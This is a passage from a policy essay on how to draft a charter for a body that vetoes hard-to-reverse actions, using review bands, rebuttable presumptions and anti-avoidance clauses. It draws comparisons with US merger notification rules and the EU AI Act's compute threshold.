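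The charter also has to specify how far back to look. With a 25-year limit, a convention could pass its amendments 26 years apart and finish in 78 years, which is short for a reflection lasting several centuries. With no limit, the total would eventually catch people who weren't trying to evade the rule. If each of a government's projects had a restoration probability of 0.95, the combined figure would fall to 0.40 by the eighteenth, even if the first seventeen were unrelated and nobody wanted to undo them.

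Aggregation therefore needs a test of which actions are related. The drafter could adapt the test from *Thomas v. Peterson* and combine two actions if one would not go ahead without the other. That would leave out the useful but permanent combinations. A broader test, which fits the veto's purpose better, would combine actions if carrying out one substantially lowers the chance of undoing another. But this test depends on a forecast, and "substantially" is as vague as the words the fixed line was meant to replace unless the drafter also gives it a number.

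### Notice and independent estimates

The merger agencies rely on notice and a waiting period to guard against early action. The charter could require notice for whole classes of action, such as every launch out of the solar system and every heritable gene edit, whatever their restoration probability. A list of classes will be incomplete, so the charter would also need a general duty to report anything similar. Most notices would concern harmless projects, which would face extra paperwork and delay.

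Penalties would be a weak substitute for notice. In 2016 Canon bought a medical equipment business from Toshiba for about $6 billion. The FTC alleged that the two firms had used a specially created company to complete the sale before notifying the agencies. Each firm agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle, together less than a tenth of one per cent of the price. A heavier fine might deter the next buyer, but it could not bring back a probe.

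There is good experimental evidence that who pays an estimator affects how optimistic the estimates are. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just inside the limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

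The guardian's charter could copy the random assignment and the central fund. The random checks would be harder to copy. Inspectors can measure a chimney again, but a second team here could only make another forecast of whether people would repeal a constitution, and independent forecasters may share blind spots. A public register of every forecast a sponsor commissions would at least stop the convention from commissioning ten and submitting only the most favorable. The charter could also discourage sponsors from withholding data by relaxing the guardian's burden of proof when they do.

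### Anti-avoidance clauses

No drafter can foresee every way around a line, so lawmakers often add a general clause against avoidance. In the American merger rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) requires the agencies to disregard any device that firms use to avoid the Act, and to apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

The best case for such clauses comes from tax law. David Weisbach, who helped develop the banking model, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a general standard against abuse lets lawmakers keep the rest of the code simple. Without it, they must write a new rule for every new tax shelter, and each rule creates more boundaries to exploit. The guardian's charter could similarly keep a single line at 0.40 and rely on the clause to stop ingenious schemes for getting under it.

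But "purpose" and "substance" are general words, and officials have interpreted them differently. Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* describes a test of whether the firms had reasons other than avoidance for the form of their deal. In an informal interpretation, FTC staff considered the reasons irrelevant as long as the structure is not a sham. A genuine transfer made solely to avoid reporting could fail the first test and pass the second.

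Interpretation of the rule has also changed over time. Suppose a company worth $110 million pays its owners a special dividend of $20 million just before a buyer takes over, so that the sale price falls to $90 million, below a reporting threshold of $100 million. Under staff guidance in place from 2003, a special dividend could never count as an avoidance device. The FTC withdrew that guidance in 2020, so a deal that had been safe became doubtful even though the rule itself hadn't changed.

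A recent deal shows how hard the clause is to apply. The chip designer NVIDIA took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes specialised AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the two firms apparently didn't notify the agencies, because NVIDIA had bought neither shares nor assets. One could argue that NVIDIA got most of what it would have gained by buying Groq, or that the deal differs from a purchase because Groq can still license its technology to others and people may change jobs.

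The sponsors of the four amendments could similarly argue in their defence that courts, taxes, armies and voting rules are separate subjects that deserve separate votes, and they might believe it. The guardian would have to judge their motives to apply a clause based on purpose. A clause based on substance would require it to decide what the amendments really amount to, and it could stretch that judgment as easily as "practically irreversible".

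The drafter can limit the damage by having the clause allow the guardian to combine actions, or to disregard a recall device that doesn't work, but not to move the line or the caps. Forecasters would then estimate the combined action's restoration probability in the usual way, and the sponsors could go ahead if it was 0.40 or more, whatever their motives. It would still be unclear what counts as one action, and that can decide the outcome. Two amendments at 0.60 each pass separately, but together they fail at 0.36 if their chances are independent.

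## Combining a fixed line with judgment and testing the result

With a single line at 0.40, the outcome for the gene edit in proposal E depends on the second decimal place, while a bare standard leaves almost everything to the guardian. A charter can also fix the outcome of the easy cases and leave room for judgment in the rest. It can send cases near the line to a separate body, let sponsors argue that the line shouldn't apply to them, or have somebody revise the numbers at set intervals. Each method gives someone new discretion, which the drafter has to weigh against the mistakes the method prevents.

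### Two lines and a review band

A review band is a range between two lines in which a separate body decides whether to veto. The formula q* = B/L shows where to put the lines when people can't agree on the ratio. Suppose they agree only that blocking a project costs between 0.5 and 0.8 times as much as a permanent mistake. Those ratios put the lines at restoration probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 respectively. Below 0.20, every ratio in the range leads to a veto, and above 0.50, every ratio leads to permission. Between those probabilities, the answer depends on the ratio.

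The guardian would therefore block the probes and the radio message (both below 0.01) and would have no power over the wetland drainage (0.85). The constitution (0.28) and the gene edit (0.40) would go to review.

Reviewers can estimate *B* and *L* for each project, while a single line for all projects can't reflect how they differ. Suppose the gene edit would prevent a fatal disease, so that blocking it costs 80 units, and a permanent mistake would cost 100. The reviewers should allow it, because the expected loss from doing so is only 60 units. If blocking the constitution costs only 50 units, they should block it, because the expected loss from allowing it is 72.

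Some proposals for international agreements on AI already use pairs of lines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit computing power. Three of those four prohibit training a model above one figure and require licensing or monitoring above a lower one. Two of the three put the lines at 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ operations, and the third puts them at 10²⁴ and 10²². The upper line is a hundred times the lower one in each proposal, but the upper lines differ between proposals by up to a factor of a thousand. Drafters may therefore agree to use two lines and still disagree about where to put them by a larger factor than the one separating the lines.

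How well a band works depends on how well its reviewers judge. Suppose that *L* is 100, that blocking costs 50 units for half the projects in the band and 80 for the other half, and that the projects' restoration probabilities are evenly spread. Perfect reviewers would block the first half and allow the second, for an average loss of 57.5 units. The average loss would be about 61.7 with a single line at 0.40, and 65 with reviewers who tossed a coin. To do better than the line, reviewers would have to judge the cost of blocking correctly in about 72% of cases, even if reviews took no time or money. One or two reviews a century would be too few to check whether they did.

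Sponsors inside the band also lose the main benefit of a rule, which is knowing in advance whether their project will pass. The drafter can limit this problem by keeping the band narrow and allowing advance rulings on early designs. The two lines still restrain the reviewers, because even a biased body couldn't stop the drainage or release the probes.

### A presumption that sponsors can rebut

Under a rebuttable presumption, a simple fact is enough to establish a legal conclusion unless someone disproves it. The European Union's AI Act uses one for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The most advanced may pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market, and their providers have extra duties. Under the main provision, published online by the European Commission as *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵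 operations of computation is presumed to have "high impact capabilities".

*Recital 111* in the Act's preamble explains why lawmakers chose a number. It describes training computation as one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do, and calls for an "initial threshold" that changes over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that training computation is an "imperfect proxy". It is useful because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, which companies can estimate fairly easily.

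Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will do so. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that this may be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

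ESM3 is a model of proteins that its developers trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it under the power to designate smaller models, partly because of the specific kind of input and output it handles.

The European Commission also allows exceptions in both directions to another threshold. Its guidelines use 10²³ training operations, together with the kind of output a model produces, to indicate whether the model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech isn't considered general-purpose, but one below 10²³ can be if it is unusually versatile. The Commission also changed this figure after a public consultation. It had based its earlier proposal partly on models that academics and non-profits had trained for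 research, and later decided that those were unrepresentative.

It is less clear what a provider must disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the number creates a presumption only of high-impact capabilities, while the Act defines systemic risk separately, and argues that a model must meet both criteria. Orrick describes the provider's task as rebutting the presumption about capabilities, but the procedure also lets providers argue about risk. A charter for the guardian could leave the same gap, so it should specify whether sponsors must show that the restoration probability is higher than the estimate or that a permanent result would do little harm.

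A rebuttable presumption gives sponsors a reason to reveal what they know. If the guardian has the burden of proof instead, sponsors benefit from hiding it. But sponsors facing a veto lose nothing by trying to rebut the presumption, and some bad arguments will succeed. If the Commission wrongly exempts a model, it can reverse the exemption, and even a model with systemic risk generally stays on the market while its provider evaluates it, reports serious incidents and protects it from attack. A guardian that accepted a bad argument for the probes could not correct the mistake.

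The power to designate models below the threshold is even less suitable for the guardian. An equivalent power would let the guardian declare the wetland drainage as bad as an irreversible action despite its 0.85. The upper line would then protect nobody, and the guardian would regain the discretion the drafter wrote the rule to prevent.

### How the European threshold has fared

The EU presumption has a short and mostly administrative record. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A few days before then, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Amendments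 in July had postponed some of the Act's other requirements but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, not the duties on general-purpose models.

The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to risky models took longer to set up. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the panel's members were not in place until June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that they were still discussing the scope of their initial work that November, although they had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. If the guardian's review body were set up formally but not yet operating, cases in the band would either face a long delay or go unreviewed, depending on the default.

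The 10²⁵ threshold has quickly become outdated. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The official text, as amended to 27 July 2026, still set it at 10²⁵.

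There are reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls behind and the threshold looks too low. But better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computation, so some models below the threshold may become as capable as those it was meant to catch. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach advanced capabilities without crossing the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. Another is to let a model do more computation each time someone uses it, which the threshold doesn't count.

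Restoration probability should remain useful for longer than training computation, because it measures the outcome the veto is about. But it is much harder to measure, and even computation is hard for outsiders to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on companies' own figures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from November 2026 that calls for the EU to build the capacity to check these figures.

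### Revising the numbers on a schedule

The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" but sets no date or formula, so the Commission can postpone an unwelcome decision. Under American merger law, the FTC has adjusted the notification thresholds every year since 2005 by a formula tied to gross national product. Nobody can postpone that adjustment, but it corrects only for economic growth, not for an error in the original figure.

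The guardian's charter needs both methods. A cost cap of 3% of a year's world output adjusts automatically as the economy grows. No index can track the ratio of *B* to *L*, because that ratio depends on what people value, which they are supposed to learn more about during the reflection period. The charter could therefore require an outside body to reconsider the two lines every 25 years and publish its reasons even if it changes nothing.

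If the date is known, sponsors who expect stricter lines will hurry to act before it, because the new lines could not apply to completed actions. The charter can reduce this incentive by applying stricter lines to every project that has not yet begun, though this is hard on a consortium that has spent decades designing to the old lines.

Revisions can also expand the mandate gradually. If each one raised the upper line by 0.05, the wetland drainage would lose its automatic permission after eight revisions, or 200 years. Outer limits would prevent this. For example, the charter could forbid revisions from raising the upper line above 0.60 unless the charter itself is amended.

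### Burdens that rise by degrees

A drafter could also replace the decisive line with what Kolber calls a "smooth" law. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) distinguishes smoothness from the choice between rules and standards. A tax that rises steadily with income, for example, is both smooth and a rule. A drafter who distrusts the guardian's discretion could therefore still choose a smooth trigger.

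Instead of a veto, sponsors could face a waiting period or a deposit that rises with reversal cost. But reversal cost alone would rank the proposals badly. The constitution's reversal cost is so low that it would need a much smaller deposit than the wetland, although the constitution is far more likely to be permanent.

A charge equal to the expected permanent loss, *qL*, works better. With *L* at 100, the charge would be 15 units for the drainage, 60 for the gene edit and 72 for the constitution. Sponsors would go ahead only if the project was worth more to them than the charge. If private and public benefits were the same, this would apply the formula with each project's own value of *B*, without a panel having to estimate *B*. Lowering *q* from 0.40 to 0.39 would reduce the charge by one unit instead of deciding whether the project could go ahead, so sponsors would gain very little by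 trimming a design.

Kolber argues that smoothing makes the law less vulnerable to mistakes in drawing lines. However, a graded charge needs accurate estimates across the whole scale, while a line needs them only for cases close to it. The economist David Friedman imagines a court that awards a quarter of the damages when there is a 0.25 chance that the defendant is liable. He suggests that one reason courts don't do this is that people don't trust juries to judge so precisely. Courts instead ask juries an easier question, whether the defendant is probably liable.

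Simple limits are also harder to manipulate. In Friedman's example, a company faces a million-dollar lawsuit. If its accountant puts the chance of losing at 0.4, the lawsuit appears in a footnote, and at 0.6 the whole million counts as a liability. The rule is crude, but it leaves less to adjust for the managers, who choose the accountant and may want to mislead investors. A graded charge wouldn't stop splitting either. If each of the four amendments that make up the constitution had a quarter of its *L* and a restoration probability of 0.73, the charges would total 27 units instead of 72.

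Graded burdens fail most clearly for actions that nothing can undo. A deposit on the wetland can pay for its restoration, but a forfeited deposit on the probes could not restore anything that was lost. The consortium might also consider any deposit small compared with the resources of a galaxy. A waiting period of one year for each percentage point of *q* would delay the probes by about 99 years. That would allow time for objections and better forecasts, but the probes would still leave before the end of a reflection lasting several centuries.

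The drafter could make the burden grow without limit as the probability of restoration approaches zero. Eventually no sponsor could bear it, which amounts to a veto, but it would stop poor sponsors sooner than rich ones, whereas a fixed veto at least treats them alike.

Deposits are more useful for actions the guardian has to allow. The government that drains the wetland could pay into a restoration fund over several decades, so that people born later would not have to pay for all of the restoration. The payments wouldn't affect whether the drainage went ahead.

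### A draft clause

A short clause can combine two lines with a review band. It uses the looser caps and measures how hard the action would be to reverse once it has taken full effect.

1. This clause covers the classes of action on a published list, and any other action that an outside court finds comparable in scale.
2. An action's restoration probability is the chance that people who want to undo it, once it has taken full effect, will restore the state that would have existed without it, or one close enough to it, within 100 years and for no more than 3% of one year's world output.
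3. One independent panel describes that state. A second then estimates the probability. Neither the guardian nor the sponsors may choose or pay the members.
4. The guardian must block the action if the estimate is below 0.20, and may not block it if the estimate is 0.50 or higher.
5. Between those figures, a review body decides. It must block the action if the expected loss from allowing it is greater than the cost of blocking it, and must otherwise allow it.
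6. Nobody may begin the action until the estimate is public and any review is over.

The list in the first item would include launches and messages to other stars, constitutions that bind most states, very large drainage schemes and heritable gene edits. With this list, the guardian would not deal with trivial permanent losses.

### The five proposals under three triggers

The clause can be compared with a single line at 0.40 and with a mandate over "practically irreversible" actions.

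| Proposal | Restoration probability | Draft clause | Single line at 0.40 | "Practically irreversible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: probes | below 0.01 | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| B: radio message | below 0.01 | Veto | Veto | Veto if the loss is secrecy, none if it is ordinary life on Earth |
| C: world constitution | 0.28 | Review | Veto | Depends on whether a legal right of repeal is enough |
| D: drained wetland | 0.85 | Free | Free | Veto if the original soils must return |
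| E: heritable gene edit | 0.40 | Review | Free at 0.40, veto at 0.39 | Depends on whether people's refusal counts |

All three triggers stop the probes. Under the bare standard, the answer for each of the other four depends on which description and caps the guardian chooses. The guardian could even adopt the tighter caps for the wetland alone, which would cut the wetland's restoration probability to 0.15.

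The single line gives definite answers, but its answer for the gene edit depends largely on luck. Under the draft clause, if forecasts have a standard error of 0.10, the edit would go to review about 82% of the time. About 16% of the time the estimate would reach 0.50 and the edit would go ahead, and about 2% of the time it would fall below 0.20 and the guardian would block the edit.

The constitution gains less from the band. The constitution is only 0.08 above the lower line, closer than it was to the single line, so about one estimate in five would lead to an automatic veto. Its supporters would therefore still have a strong interest in that estimate, even without a line at 0.40 to dispute.

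### Faults that the clause leaves

The clause blocks the radio message even if the message is harmless. If a permanent effect would cost 10 units on average and blocking costs 20, the guardian should allow the message even though it is certain to be irreversible. The lower line is wrong here because the drafter derived it from a ratio of *B* to *L* between 0.5 and 0.8, and the ratio in this case is 2.

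A rebuttable presumption could help the observatory by letting sponsors below 0.20 try to prove that a permanent result would do less harm than a veto. But the consortium behind the probes would use the same procedure, and one mistaken decision in its favour would be final. The drafter has to choose between sometimes blocking a harmless message and giving the consortium a chance to avoid the veto through argument. Renewable vetoes would partly solve this, since the observatory could return with better evidence.

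The clause also lets the constitution through if the convention splits it into four amendments, because each one, at 0.73, is well above the upper line. The clause therefore needs a seventh item requiring a single estimate of the chance of undoing related actions together.

That item is hard to word. A test that combines actions when one makes another harder to undo would miss the amendments if the chances of repealing them were independent. A better test combines all the actions that people would have to undo to restore the earlier state. If the panel describes that state as a world without a common constitution, all four amendments count and the combined figure is 0.28, which leads to review. But the panel's description then also determines which actions are combined. A broad enough description could combine so many of a government's unrelated projects that they failed, so the panel should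 have to describe the state before it knows which actions the guardian wants to combine.

Disputes would move from the single line to the two edges of the band. Sponsors of a project at 0.47 would try to raise its figure to 0.50 to avoid review, while opponents of the constitution would look for evidence that its figure was 0.19. The edges also depend on the range of ratios people accept. Someone who thinks a permanent mistake could be a hundred times worse than a blocked project has a ratio of 0.01, which puts the line at 0.99. If the band had to include that view, it would stretch from 0.20 to 0.99, the wetland would also go to review, and the rule would settle only the two cases that hardly anyone would dispute.

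### Does a second line double the sorites?

A critic could object that a band raises the sorites paradox at two cutoffs instead of one. If nobody can justify treating 0.40 differently from 0.39, the cutoffs at 0.20 and 0.50 have the same problem.

The paradox depends on a premise that is plausible for "practically irreversible" but false for "below 0.20", because the charter gives "below 0.20" a sharp boundary. Adding a second number therefore doesn't create a second paradox, but both numbers can still be criticized as arbitrary.

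The complaint is weaker at both edges of the band, because less depends on each line. Under the single line, a project that drops from 0.40 to 0.39 goes from permission to a veto, while under the band, a project that drops from 0.50 to 0.49 goes from permission to a review. If reviewers allow half the projects they see, the sponsors' chance of permission falls by half instead of to zero. The band therefore makes the law a little smoother, in Kolber's sense, and keeps the automatic veto.

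A misplaced edge also does less damage on average. If cases are evenly distributed and the drafter puts the lower line at 0.25 instead of 0.20, one case in twenty gets an automatic veto when it should have gone to review. On the earlier assumptions, good reviewers would have blocked half of those cases anyway. Blocking the other half adds an average of 2.5 units each, so the mistake adds about 0.06 units averaged over all cases, compared with 0.125 for the same mistake with a single line.

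The critic is right that somebody still has to choose the edges of the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and that the range is no more precise than the opinions behind it. A third line to soften the second would leave that choice in place and add another procedure and another edge to argue about, so there is little reason to use more than two.

### A checklist for judging a draft

The same questions apply to any draft of the trigger, whether it uses one line, two lines or a presumption.

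- Who estimates the restoration probability? The draft should name a body that neither the guardian nor the sponsors choose or pay, and specify how it combines forecasts that disagree. It should also fix the caps and require a description of the earlier state before anyone makes an estimate. The EU's reliance on companies' own figures is a warning, although those figures are much easier to check than a forecast of repeal.
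- Who decides jurisdiction? The guardian should not rule on whether an action is on the list or comparable to one that is. The outside court should have no say on whether the project is a good idea.
- What does the draft aggregate? It should say which actions count as one, how far back to look and whether the cost cap applies to the total. A number can help. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes one from the EU guidelines, under which a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation.
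- What happens if no ruling comes? The EU procedure sets no deadline for ruling on a provider's arguments. American merger law lets firms proceed when the waiting period ends, which would be reckless for the probes. But if silence always means a veto, the review body can block a project without giving reasons. The draft could keep the project on hold for two years and then pass the case to a substitute panel with its own deadline.
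- When does someone revise the numbers? The draft should give a date, name a body other than the guardian and limit how far each revision can go. It should also say which numbers apply to a project that is already waiting for a decision.
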